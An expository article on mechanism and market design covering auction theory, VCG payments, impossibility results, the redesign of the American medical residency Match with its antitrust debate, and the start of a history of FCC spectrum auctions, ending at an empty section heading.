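# Market and mechanism design: engineering rules for social goals, from spectrum auctions and kidney exchange to populations of AI agents

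## What mechanism design is and how a social goal becomes a design problem

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-writer does not. An auctioneer may want a painting to go to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know their values. A government may want to build the roads that citizens think are worth the money, but citizens who expect to pay for them have reason to understate how much they want them. Market design grew out of this theory and is the practical work of building or repairing the rules of a particular market or allocation system.

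Most economic theory starts from an existing institution and predicts its outcomes. Mechanism design reverses the order. The designer first fixes the goal, then asks whether any set of rules could reach it and, if so, what those rules would look like. This is why Eric Maskin called it the "engineering" side of economics in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007). He shared the 2007 prize in economics with Leonid Hurwicz and Roger Myerson for laying the foundations of the field.

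Mechanism design grew out of a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner could match or even outdo a free market, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. By Maskin's account, Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because neither side had defined terms such as "decentralization" or had the mathematics to finish its arguments. Hayek did contribute one lasting idea in 1945, that economic institutions serve to communicate what scattered individuals know about their own wants and resources. Hurwicz built a formal model of such communication in 1960, and in 1972 he added the question of why anyone would communicate honestly. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) treats that second step as pivotal.

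Maskin reports a broad consensus that Hayek and Mises were right in the original quarrel, provided two conditions hold. There must be enough buyers and sellers that none has much market power, and there must be no significant externalities, meaning effects on people outside the transaction. If either condition fails, some other mechanism can generally improve on the market.

### The parts of a design problem

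A designer who knew which outcome was best would not need a mechanism. A government that knew exactly which roads its citizens valued could order them built by law, Maskin points out, and an auctioneer who knew the bidders' values could give the painting to the bidder who valued it most. The difficulty is that participants have private information, which the designer lacks. This is usually how much each participant values each outcome, and economists call it the participant's type.

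A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, described it as having two parts. The first is the list of moves open to each participant, such as the bids a bidder may submit or the names a voter may mark. The second is an outcome function, which assigns a result, such as who won the election or who got the painting and at what price, to every combination of moves. The mechanism does not include participants' preferences. Hurwicz insisted on this separation because a legislature can change moves and consequences directly but has to take preferences as it finds them.

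The rules and people's preferences together define a game, and the designer has to predict how people will play it. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The Independent Institute, an American think tank, explains mechanism design with the example of a parent dividing a cake between two children. The parent wants a fair division but does not know which child cares about the icing, and does not need to find out if one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. The child who cuts expects to be left with the less attractive piece, and so cuts the cake into two pieces that he or she would be equally happy to eat.

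### From a vague aim to a property that rules can have

In that example, "fair" implicitly meant that neither child would rather have the other's piece, a property that can be checked for any division. But fairness can be defined in other ways, and a parent who thinks the hungrier child should get more would reject the same result. Every design problem involves a choice of this kind, and it is not a mathematical one.

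Maskin gives an example in which an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants both to be "reasonably happy" with the fuel, which he defines as each getting a first or second choice. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings depend on whether they give most weight to the present (state 1) or to the future (state 2). Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not.

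| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Fuel that meets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Suppose the authority just asks which state holds and tosses a coin when the answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority learns nothing and gets the right fuel half the time.

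In Maskin's alternative, Alice picks Top or Bottom and Bob picks Left or Right, without any reference to the state. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear, so she picks Top. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob expects Bottom and prefers gas to nuclear, so he picks Right. The authority gets the right fuel in both states, even though it does not know the state and neither consumer cares about its goal.

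Some goals cannot be achieved by any set of rules. Maskin changes the example so that Bob's ranking is the same in both states and Alice's differs only in the order of her two worst fuels, coal and nuclear. The authority now wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. But oil has not dropped below any other fuel in anyone's ranking, so whatever pair of moves led to oil in state 1 is still an equilibrium in state 2, and the authority can get oil when it wants nuclear. Maskin proved that a mechanism's equilibria can always match a goal only if the goal satisfies a condition economists call monotonicity. This requires that if an outcome is right in one state, and in another state it has not dropped below any alternative in anyone's ranking, the goal must count it as right there too.

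Efficiency, like fairness, needs a precise definition. Economists usually mean Pareto efficiency, which holds when no participant can be made better off without making another worse off. This is a modest standard, since an outcome in which one person gets everything can meet it. A seller may also want other things from an auction, such as revenue. Myerson studied a seller who has no use for the item and faces bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that this seller should refuse any price below 50 to maximise expected revenue. If no bidder values the item at 50 or more, it goes unsold even though some bidder valued it more than the seller did. Revenue and efficiency can both be defined precisely, but the designer has to choose between them here.

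### An auction in which honesty pays

The standard example of a successful design is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose Carla values the item at 10 and Dev, the only other bidder, values it at 7. If both bid their values, Carla wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while Dev gets and pays nothing. Carla can't do better with a different bid, because any other bid above 7 wins at the same price, and any bid below 7 loses her the item and the gain of 3. Dev can't do better either. Any bid below 10 still loses, and a bid above 10 wins but makes him pay 10 for something he values at 7, a loss of 3.

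The same reasoning holds for any numbers. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price, which is the rival's bid. Winning is worthwhile exactly when the rival's bid is below the bidder's own value, and an honest bid wins in exactly those cases. In a first-price auction, by contrast, Carla gains nothing by bidding 10, so she has to bid less and guess how much less. If she bids 6 and Dev bids 6.50, the item goes to Dev, who values it less.

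Vickrey's mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Many designs meet only a weaker standard, incentive compatibility, under which honest reporting is each participant's best choice given what they expect of the others. (Hurwicz's own 1972 definition of incentive compatibility was the stricter one.) The weaker standard gives the designer more options, but the design then depends on assumptions about what participants believe about each other. The economist Robert Wilson urged designers to rely less on such assumptions.

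Even a strategy-proof auction can have equilibria in which people don't bid honestly, as Rothkopf has objected, because honest bidding is never worse than the alternatives but often no better. Suppose Dev bids 20 and Carla, expecting this, bids 0. Dev wins and pays nothing, and Carla could win only by paying 20. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, so Dev gets the item even though Carla values it more.

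### The general payment rule

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, recount that economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 then found that the same idea works for group decisions such as whether to build a bridge. Participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them in money, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the loss that his or her presence causes the others: the others' welfare without participant *i*, minus the others' welfare with *i* present. In symbols,

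*pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(x\*)*

where *x\** is the outcome with the highest total for everyone, *x₋ᵢ* is the outcome the designer would pick if *i* were absent, and *W₋ᵢ* adds up the reported values of everyone except *i*. Without Carla, Dev would have the item and a welfare of 7; with her there, he has 0. She pays 7. Dev's presence takes nothing from Carla, so he pays 0. The second-price auction is thus a special case of what economists now call the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, mechanism.

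The formula shows why the mechanism is strategy-proof. Participant *i*'s net payoff, the value of *x\** to *i* minus the payment, equals the whole group's welfare at *x\** minus *W₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ)*. Nothing *i* reports can change that last term, so *i* can influence only the group's total welfare, which the designer maximises correctly only if *i* reports the truth. This assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to a participant whatever the decision.

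The payments in a VCG mechanism may not match the cost of the project. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and three villagers value it at 50, 40 and 30. The village should build it, because the total value of 120 exceeds the cost. Each villager pays the part of the cost that the other two valuations do not cover, which is 20 for the first, 10 for the second and nothing for the third. These payments raise only 30 of the 90 needed. In other cases the mechanism collects too much, and returning the surplus to the participants removes their incentive to report their valuations honestly, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

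Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer who requires only incentive compatibility can get an efficient decision and balance the budget. But their mechanism violates the participation constraint, the requirement that joining leave no one worse off than staying out, because some people, knowing their own values, would rather not join. Later work found that when participation is voluntary and consent must be unanimous, the chance of funding a public project can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when everybody knows that all could gain from it. The Academy links this result to farming history, noting that English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, which needed unanimity for such decisions. The match with the theory is suggestive, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

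Practice lagged far behind theory. When Rothkopf listed the practical objections to VCG, he knew of no commercial use of the general mechanism beyond simple Vickrey auctions. Facebook has since used VCG to sell advertising space.

### Why designers can confine themselves to honest mechanisms

There are infinitely many possible mechanisms, so a designer who fails to find a good one may have missed it. The revelation principle lets the designer search only incentive-compatible mechanisms in which participants report their types, because any outcome reached in equilibrium under any mechanism is also the outcome of one of these.

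The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which each type of participant plays some strategy, possibly a deceptive one. Suppose a trusted mediator instead asks participants to report their types in confidence, works out the move each reported type would have made in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. A participant who gained by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing the strategy of the type they pretended to be. That cannot happen in an equilibrium, so honesty is a best choice and the outcome is the same as before.

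The principle is a tool for analysis, and real institutions seldom look like the mediator. It is most useful for impossibility proofs, because if no honest mechanism can reach a goal, no mechanism can reach it in equilibrium. It does not rule out other, worse equilibria in the same mechanism.

### Two limits

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the best-known limit on decisions without money. It applies when a group must choose one of at least three alternatives, each of which can win, and members may rank them in any order. The only strategy-proof rule without randomness is then dictatorship, in which one pre-selected person always gets their favourite.

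Ordinary voting illustrates the problem. Suppose three voters favour A, three favour B, and a seventh ranks C first, B second and A last. If ties go to A, then A wins when the seventh voter honestly votes for C, but B wins if that voter falsely votes for B. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer way of counting removes every such opportunity. Their result does not apply when there are only two alternatives, where majority voting is strategy-proof. Rules can also be strategy-proof when they use payments, as VCG shows, or when preferences are restricted, for instance when each participant cares only about his or her own assignment.

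Even when payments are allowed, some goals are out of reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a seller and a buyer each have a private value for an object, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, voluntary and fully efficient without an outside subsidy. In his lecture, Myerson gives an example in which the object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. The two values are independent, and each person's two possible values are equally likely. Trade would benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

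A mediator might set the price halfway between the values the two sides report. If a seller whose true value is $0 admits it and the buyer is honest, the price is $10 or $50 with equal chances, so his expected gain is $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, and his expected gain is $45. So he lies, and sometimes a worthwhile trade falls through. The best mediator makes lying less attractive by deliberately letting some good trades fail. When exactly one side is eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the reluctant side no profit. One in nine of the beneficial trades is lost. By the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure can do better.

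The VCG payments would restore efficiency here, but a third party would have to subsidize every sale, because the buyer would pay the seller's value and the seller would receive the buyer's higher value.

Who owns the object at the start also matters. Myerson shows that if the owner is the person whose value is $20 or $100, a fixed price of $50 that either side may refuse always leaves the object with whoever values it more. The Academy concludes that governments selling public assets cannot count on resale to correct a bad first allocation, because the later trade between private parties faces the same obstacle.

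### From theorems to working markets

These results assume that people make only the moves the rules allow. Hurwicz devoted much of his Nobel lecture to what happens when they don't. He argued that nobody in a Nash equilibrium gains by switching to another legal move, but somebody may gain from an illegal one, so equilibria are not self-enforcing. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, and it requires money, information and officials who may themselves need watching. He said that "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia" where enforcement is impossible or too expensive.

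Alvin Roth found a different gap between theory and practice. In 1995 the organisation that matches new American doctors to their first hospital jobs asked him to redesign its procedure. He had co-written a book on such matching, but none of its theorems applied directly, because they left out complications of the real market, such as married couples looking for two jobs in one city. Only the counterexamples still applied. They showed that a stable matching, one in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, might not exist. They didn't show how often that would happen or how much harm it would do, so the theory lacked what Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, called "a sense of magnitudes".

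Roth compared market design to designing suspension bridges. The simple physical model, with gravity as the only force and perfectly rigid beams, is elegant and general, but engineers must also account for metal, soil, water and wind. They study many of these complications with physical or computer models because they cannot solve the equations. Roth argued that market designers need laboratory experiments and computation as well as game theory, since a designer has a "responsibility for detail" that a theorist does not.

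In online auctions, a detail as small as the closing rule can change when people bid. Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared eBay, which then closed its auctions at a fixed time, with Amazon, which kept each auction open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bids bunched near the end on eBay but not on Amazon. Because the two sites also differed in other ways, Roth and Ockenfels, with Dan Ariely, tested both closing rules in a laboratory, using the same goods and assigning bidders at random, and found the same difference.

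In Roth's account, computation also lets a designer run a proposed procedure on real data from past years and count how often the feared problem occurs. His argument draws mainly on two projects, the doctors' market, where he was the designer, and the American spectrum auctions, so it rests on practical experience rather than a controlled comparison of design methods. Time pressure still strengthens the argument, because both projects, and the design of electricity markets, had only about a year from commission to delivery, and Roth had to choose a procedure for the doctors before anyone could prove that it would always work.

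## Matching doctors to hospitals

The American market for new doctors already had a clearinghouse when Roth began to redesign it in 1995. Medical schools and hospitals had set it up in the early 1950s because ordinary offers and acceptances had failed twice. At first, hospitals hired students far too early. After the medical schools stopped that, students and hospitals could not settle their offers in the time allowed.

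### Why deadlines did not work

Internships, the first hospital jobs of new doctors, appeared around 1900. Hospitals offered more of them than there were graduates to fill them, so they competed for good students partly by signing them slightly before rival hospitals did. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth 1984) traces how appointments then moved earlier and earlier, a process economists call unravelling. In the 1920s the Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April of the final year and urged others to do the same, but it soon gave up. By 1939 hospitals were making most appointments around Christmas of the final year, and by 1944 the usual date was the start of the third year of medical school, two years before the job began. Hospitals were hiring students before anyone had seen their clinical work and before the students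 knew what kind of medicine they liked.

All the hospitals would have preferred to hire late, but each gained by moving slightly ahead of the others, so resolutions and appeals achieved nothing. Medical schools in New York agreed to withhold letters of recommendation, but hastily dropped the rule when they found that students in two neighbouring cities were filling all the vacancies there. In 1945 the country's medical schools agreed not to release transcripts or letters before a common date. This stopped the race, because early hiring disrupted the schools' teaching and gained them nothing.

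The second failure occurred between offer and answer. A student with an offer from her third-choice hospital and a place on the waiting list of her second choice wanted to wait as long as possible before answering. When a student refused late, the hospital's next candidates had often gone elsewhere, and some students accepted one job and then left it for a better one. The medical associations kept shortening the time students had to decide, from ten days in 1945 to about a week in 1946. In 1949 the medical schools proposed twelve hours, starting with a telegram at 12:01 a.m., and the hospitals' association rejected even that as too long.

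No deadline could have fixed this, because a waiting list moves only when someone higher up declines an offer, and that person is often waiting for news from another list. A shorter deadline ends this chain of offers earlier, so more people have to decide without knowing which other offers they would have received.

The associations then agreed to try a central office. Students and hospitals would apply and interview as before, then each would send the office a ranking of the other side, and the office would match them. The first proposed procedure paired students and hospitals that had ranked each other first, then students with hospitals that had put them in a second group, and so on down. A student who ranked an unlikely favourite first could therefore lose a good second choice, which might be full by the time the office got to it. Students noticed this flaw and, according to the House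 Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a staff report from the committee's Republican majority, refused en masse to use the procedure. They proposed their own, in which every match stayed tentative until the student got a better one.

The organisers gave in and used a procedure of this kind for the 1951–52 hiring season. It placed 98 per cent of the 5,681 students who took part, 84 per cent of them in their first choice, largely because there were 10,414 jobs on offer. But more than 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals joined voluntarily in the first years, after a decade of turmoil. The clearinghouse is now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), or simply the Match, and the jobs are called residencies.

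### Deferred acceptance on a small example

Roth showed that the 1951 procedure always gives the same result as deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 without knowing about the doctors. In deferred acceptance one side applies, the other side holds its best applications so far, and nothing is final until the end. Suppose three students and three hospitals with one job each have these preferences:

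| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | Lake | Hill | City |
| Cleo | City | Hill | Lake |
| City Hospital | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| Lake Hospital | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Hill Hospital | Cleo | Ben | Ana |

When the students apply, the procedure takes three rounds:

1. Ana and Cleo apply to City, and Ben applies to Lake. City holds Cleo and rejects Ana. Lake holds Ben.
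2. Ana applies to Lake, which prefers her to Ben. Lake holds Ana and rejects Ben.
3. Ben applies to Hill, which holds him. Nobody is left to apply, so the matches become final: Ana at Lake, Ben at Hill and Cleo at City.

If Lake had been unable to change its first answer, Ana would have ended up at Hill, even though she and Lake would both have preferred each other to what they got. Economists call such a pair a blocking pair. A stable matching has no blocking pairs and gives nobody a partner they find unacceptable.

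Deferred acceptance always ends in a stable matching, and the proof is short. The procedure must stop, because no student applies to the same hospital twice. Now suppose a student prefers some hospital to the one she got. She applied in order of preference, so that hospital must have rejected her, either immediately or after tentatively accepting her. It did so only because applicants it preferred had filled all its places, and it later replaced them only with applicants it liked even better. The hospital therefore prefers everyone it has to her, so the two are not a blocking pair.

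There can be more than one stable matching. If the hospitals make the offers in this example, City goes to Ben, Lake to Ana and Hill to Cleo in one round. Every hospital gets its first choice, but Ben now has his third choice instead of his second, and Cleo has her second instead of her first. Gale and Shapley proved that, when preferences contain no ties, the version in which students apply gives every student the best job they could have in any stable matching, and the version in which hospitals make the offers does the same for hospitals. The best stable matching for one side is the worst stable matching for the other. The Match of 1951 was the version in which hospitals make the offers.

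In this simple model, the choice does not affect which students find jobs or which jobs stay empty, because both are the same in every stable matching. Two critics wrote in 1981 that a procedure favouring students would worsen the shortage of doctors in rural and inner-city hospitals, but in the model, switching to another stable procedure would neither worsen the shortage nor ease it.

### Who can gain by misreporting

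When the students apply, no student can gain by submitting a false ranking. Asking for an unlikely favourite first doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere, because hospitals judge late applications the same as early ones. The procedure is therefore strategy-proof for students, but not for hospitals. For example, City could have got Ben by listing only him as acceptable, because Ana and Cleo would have had to go elsewhere and Ben would have lost out at both Lake and Hill.

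When the hospitals make the offers, some students can gain in the same way. If Ben leaves City off his list, City offers its job to Cleo, who gives up Hill for it. Hill then offers its job to Ben, who gets his second choice instead of his third. But if he also leaves off Hill, he ends up with no job, so the trick requires knowing a lot about everyone else's rankings.

The organisers of the early Match told participants that honesty was best for everybody. Roth showed that this was not quite right, and that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for both sides, so the designer has to decide which side to protect. The only students who can gain by misreporting their preferences under the hospitals' version are those who would get a different job under the students' version. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many such students there are, which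 could not be worked out from the theory.

### Does stability matter in practice?

A blocking pair can do something about its complaint. A doctor who has been assigned her third choice needs only two phone calls to learn whether a hospital she prefers would take her. If many doctors make such calls and succeed, people will stop waiting for the clearinghouse. To test this reasoning, Roth listed the clearinghouses he knew of, most of them for health professions, and recorded whether each produced stable matchings and whether it had lasted. Counting his entries as of 2002 gives this:

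| | Still in use | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9 | 0 |
| Unstable | 2 | 5 |

One of the nine, for Canadian lawyers, had lost British Columbia in 1996. Another of the entries covers about thirty American medical specialties.

The pattern is strong, but the markets differed in other ways. The best comparison is among regions of Britain, where doctors did similar jobs in the same health system. Edinburgh adopted an unstable procedure in 1967 and replaced it in 1969 with a stable one that lasted. Cardiff's stable procedure also lasted, while Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield abandoned unstable ones. The two unstable procedures that survived, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, served the smallest markets, and each placed the graduates of one medical school in its own teaching hospitals. The American Match's long life is weaker evidence than it looks, because participation has not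 been entirely free. The House Judiciary Committee notes that from 1972 hospitals in the Match could hire American final-year students only through it.

Newcastle's procedure multiplied the rankings that a hospital and a student gave each other, and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A hospital and a student who ranked each other fourth had a product of 16, so the hospital might instead get its fifteenth choice if that student had ranked it first, for a product of 15. John Kagel and Roth compared this rule with Edinburgh's in a laboratory, where they could keep everything else the same.

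Each experimental market had twelve subjects, six playing firms and six playing workers, who earned between $4 and $16 for a match. There were three hiring periods. Matching in the first cost each partner $2, matching in the second cost each $1, and matching in the third was free. Firms could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited risked ending up unmatched. The subjects first played ten markets with no clearinghouse, and many of them matched early despite the cost. They then played fifteen more in which a clearinghouse handled the last period. Half the sessions used Edinburgh's rule and half used Newcastle's.

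Before the clearinghouse was introduced, the subjects together lost around $8 out of a possible $24 per market by matching early. In the first five markets with a clearinghouse, Edinburgh's rule and Newcastle's did about equally well. By the last five, early matching had fallen under Edinburgh's rule but not under Newcastle's. The subjects apparently had to learn from experience which clearinghouse was worth waiting for.

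The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be where careers are at stake, but it makes it less likely that some other difference between the cities explains their histories. Utku Ünver later ran the same kind of test on the type of procedure used at Cambridge and the London Hospital and found it no better than Newcastle's. This suggests that those two clearinghouses survived because their markets were unusual, not because of their rules.

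### Couples and the redesign of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s students widely suspected that the Match favoured hospitals and that clever applicants could game it. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen took up the complaint, and the NRMP's board asked Roth to design a new procedure and compare it with the old one. The simple theory, which suggested having applicants propose to hospitals, did not cover couples or individual applicants who needed two positions.

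Around 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were members of couples. Before 1983, a couple had to name a "leading member", whom the Match placed first before looking for a job nearby for the other. A couple could end up with one excellent job and one bad one in Boston even when two hospitals in New York would gladly have taken them both. Many couples found jobs outside the Match instead. From 1983 couples could rank pairs of jobs, which brought many of them back to the Match but made the mathematics much harder. Other applicants needed a first-year job to go with a specialist job in the second year, and some hospitals wanted to move unfilled places from one programme to another.

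One couple can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose North Hospital and South Hospital each have one job, and Gita and Hugo will accept only a job for her at North together with one for him at South. Ines prefers North to South but would take either. North prefers Gita to Ines, and South prefers Ines to Hugo. If the couple get the two jobs, South and Ines would rather have each other. If Ines takes South, North is empty and she would rather be there. If she takes North, the couple can apply to both hospitals, and both will accept, because North prefers Gita and South is empty.

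Deferred acceptance fails for a related reason. In the simple market, a hospital never regrets a rejection, because it already has someone better. With couples, a hospital may reject Ines to hold Gita, then lose Gita because another hospital has dropped her partner, Hugo. The simple theory's other positive results also no longer hold with couples, including the guarantee that ranking hospitals honestly is an applicant's best strategy.

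*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* describes how Roth and Elliott Peranson, who ran a company that operated matching programmes, went ahead without those guarantees. Their procedure starts with every job empty and adds applicants one at a time. Each applicant goes down their list until a hospital will hold the application, and anyone displaced starts moving down too. If a couple's move empties a job elsewhere, the procedure puts that hospital on a list for checking. Applicants who would form a blocking pair with it then start again from the top of their lists. The procedure repeats this until no blocking pairs remain, and it checks whether it is stuck in a loop.

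Computer trials settled details that the theory did not cover. The procedure found a stable matching in every trial. The order in which applicants entered changed about one match in 10,000, and not in any consistent direction, but the procedure went in circles least often when single applicants entered first and couples last.

Roth and Peranson then ran the old and new procedures on the actual rankings submitted in five earlier years. They also looked for applicants who could have gained by cutting their lists short, as Ben did. Testing everyone separately would have taken too long, so they shortened all the lists at once, restored those of applicants who had not gained, and repeated this until the number of shortened lists stopped falling. That final number is an upper limit on how many applicants could have gained, because some of those remaining may have benefited from other people's shortened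 lists.

| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who submitted rankings | 20,071 | 20,916 | 22,353 | 22,937 | 24,749 |
| Better off under the new procedure | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Worse off under the new procedure | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Could gain by a shorter list, old procedure (at most) | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Could gain by a shorter list, new procedure (at most) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

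In the simple theory, the count in the third row should be zero, and no applicant should be able to gain by misreporting preferences under the new procedure. Both predictions failed, but only for a handful of people. The disputed choice affected about one applicant in a thousand.

One objection was that applicants might already have been gaming the old Match, in which case their submitted rankings would hide how much they could gain by it. So Roth and Peranson simulated markets without couples, drawing the true preferences at random. When everybody ranked everybody, more than 90 per cent of applicants had different jobs in different stable matchings once there were 1,000 on each side. When each applicant ranked only 15 hospitals and there were more than 10,000 jobs, the figure was below 0.1 per cent, much as in the real data. Real applicants rank only places where they have had an interview,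 and few have more than 15. The Match is hard to manipulate partly because interviews are expensive and so keep applicants' lists short, which the designers did not choose.

These numbers also made the redesign politically easy. Hospitals had little to lose from a procedure that favoured applicants, and the board adopted it in May 1997 for use from 1998. The NRMP could also simply advise applicants to report their true preferences, because almost none of them could gain by misreporting, none could tell whether they were among the few who could, and the rest could only harm themselves. Deferred acceptance later spread to other markets, including the assignment of pupils to public schools.

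For years, researchers could only conjecture why stable matchings kept turning up despite the couples. In *Matching with Couples* (2013), Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved that as a market grows, a stable matching becomes almost certain to exist if couples are few and preference lists are short compared with the size of the market. Placing a couple can displace other doctors, but a large market has so many other openings that the chain of displacements usually ends before it reaches the couple again. The result does not offer the same assurance for markets in which couples are a large share of applicants.

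### Does the Match hold down pay?

Hospitals set residency pay before the match, applicants consider it when ranking programs, and nobody negotiates after the matches come out. In 2002, three former residents brought a class action claiming that this arrangement broke antitrust law by suppressing competition over pay. First-year residents then earned about $35,700 a year, or roughly $10 an hour.

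In February 2004 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead against the NRMP and several other defendants. Two months later Congress attached a clause to an unrelated pensions bill that protected residency matching from antitrust suits and barred the use of the Match as evidence in them. The judge dismissed the case that August, saying that the residents had won a victory in court and Congress had "snatched it away". So no court ever decided whether the Match lowered pay.

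Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin gave the residents' claim a theoretical basis in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006). In their model, each hospital must set one salary before it knows which doctor it will get. Because it cannot offer more to a particular doctor it wants, it has less reason to bid. Pay ends up below the competitive level and more equal across doctors than their productivity would justify, and hospitals gain nearly as much as doctors lose. Doctors still go to roughly the right hospitals, so a market can look efficient and stable even when one side is underpaid.

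Several economists replied, including Roth, who had designed the algorithm. He summarises the exchange on *Al Roth's Game Theory, Experimental Economics, and Market Design Page*. Kojima showed that the compression of pay may disappear when hospitals hire more than one doctor, as most do. Muriel Niederle modelled the contracts that the Match actually allows and found that they need not prevent a competitive result. Niederle and Roth compared pay in medical subspecialties that used a match with pay in those that did not, and found no difference. When the match for gastroenterologists collapsed in the late 1990s, their pay did not rise.

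This evidence counts against the idea that a match lowers pay in the specialty that uses it, but it is less useful for judging the whole system. Hospitals mostly pay residents by year of training, not by specialty, so pay in one small specialty might not change even if abolishing the Match everywhere would raise pay. In Bulow and Levin's model, the harm comes from each hospital posting a single salary, which deferred acceptance does not require. Vincent Crawford proposed keeping the match but letting hospitals offer different salaries to different doctors.

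In April 2025, Representative Victoria Spartz reintroduced a bill to repeal the Match's antitrust exemption, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in May. According to the AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, critics at the hearing said the Match restricted residents' pay and mobility, defenders warned of disorder without it, and some of the discussion was about reforms short of repeal. The AAMC is the medical colleges' association and supports the Match. In December, the NRMP (2025) wrote that medical organisations should not have to face "frivolous antitrust lawsuits" for taking part in a match.

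The majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee published their case for repeal in March 2026, when the bill had still not become law. They report that residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half the median for nurse practitioners, and that over 95 per cent of hospitals start all their residents on the same salary. They also object to a rule, in force since 2013, that requires participating programmes to fill all their positions through the Match or another national matching plan. Another objection is to the penalties for refusing an assigned job, which can shut an applicant out for one to three years or permanently.

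The rule and the penalties do make it harder to bargain outside the Match. The pay figures are weaker evidence, because doctors need a residency to get a licence and would have little bargaining power under any hiring system while jobs are scarce. The staff also blame the Match for the thousands of applicants left without a residency each year, but 52,498 people registered in 2025 for 43,237 positions, and no matching procedure can place more people than there are jobs.

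The old crowding has moved to an earlier stage of hiring. In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, Roth (2026) writes that the Match still handles offers and acceptances well, but that electronic applications have clogged the application and interview stage. Two recent lawsuits concern that stage. In one, a software company accuses a competitor of unfair practices in the market for application systems. In the other, a doctor accuses the AAMC of running its application service as a monopoly and overcharging applicants.

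## Selling radio spectrum by simultaneous auction

While Roth was redesigning the doctors' match, other economists were designing auctions for the right to use radio frequencies. A spectrum licence lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences to private users. Unlike the Match, the auctions could use prices. But the designers had more than 2,500 licences to sell, and the value of one licence often depended on which others the buyer held.

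### Hearings, lotteries and the law of 1993

The FCC used to settle rival claims to a frequency through hearings, in which it compared the applicants' plans and chose the one that best served the public interest. Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Wilson for their work on auctions, writes in *Auction Research Evolving* (2021) that mobile phones brought hundreds of applications for some small areas in the early 1980s, too many for the FCC to handle through hearings.

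Congress let the FCC award licences by lottery from 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026), checking the applicants took 20 months in one case, and some winners never meant to offer a service but wanted to resell the licence. At best, a telephone company soon bought it. At worst, the winner left it unused for years while people in the area went without a service. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that tradable licences would end up with whoever could use them best, but the lotteries showed that this could take a long time.

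In 1993 Congress told the FCC to hold auctions instead, with several goals. It wanted the auctions to bring new services to the public quickly, including in rural areas, and to spread licences among competing and diverse owners, such as small firms and firms owned by women and minorities. It also wanted them to recover some of the spectrum's value for the public and to promote efficient use of the spectrum. Milgrom calls efficient and intensive use the primary goal and revenue a secondary one, while the Congressional Research Service lists the objectives without ranking them. Selling each licence to the highest bidder may not serve all of these goals, because that bidder may be a company that already dominates the area.

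### Earlier auctions that failed

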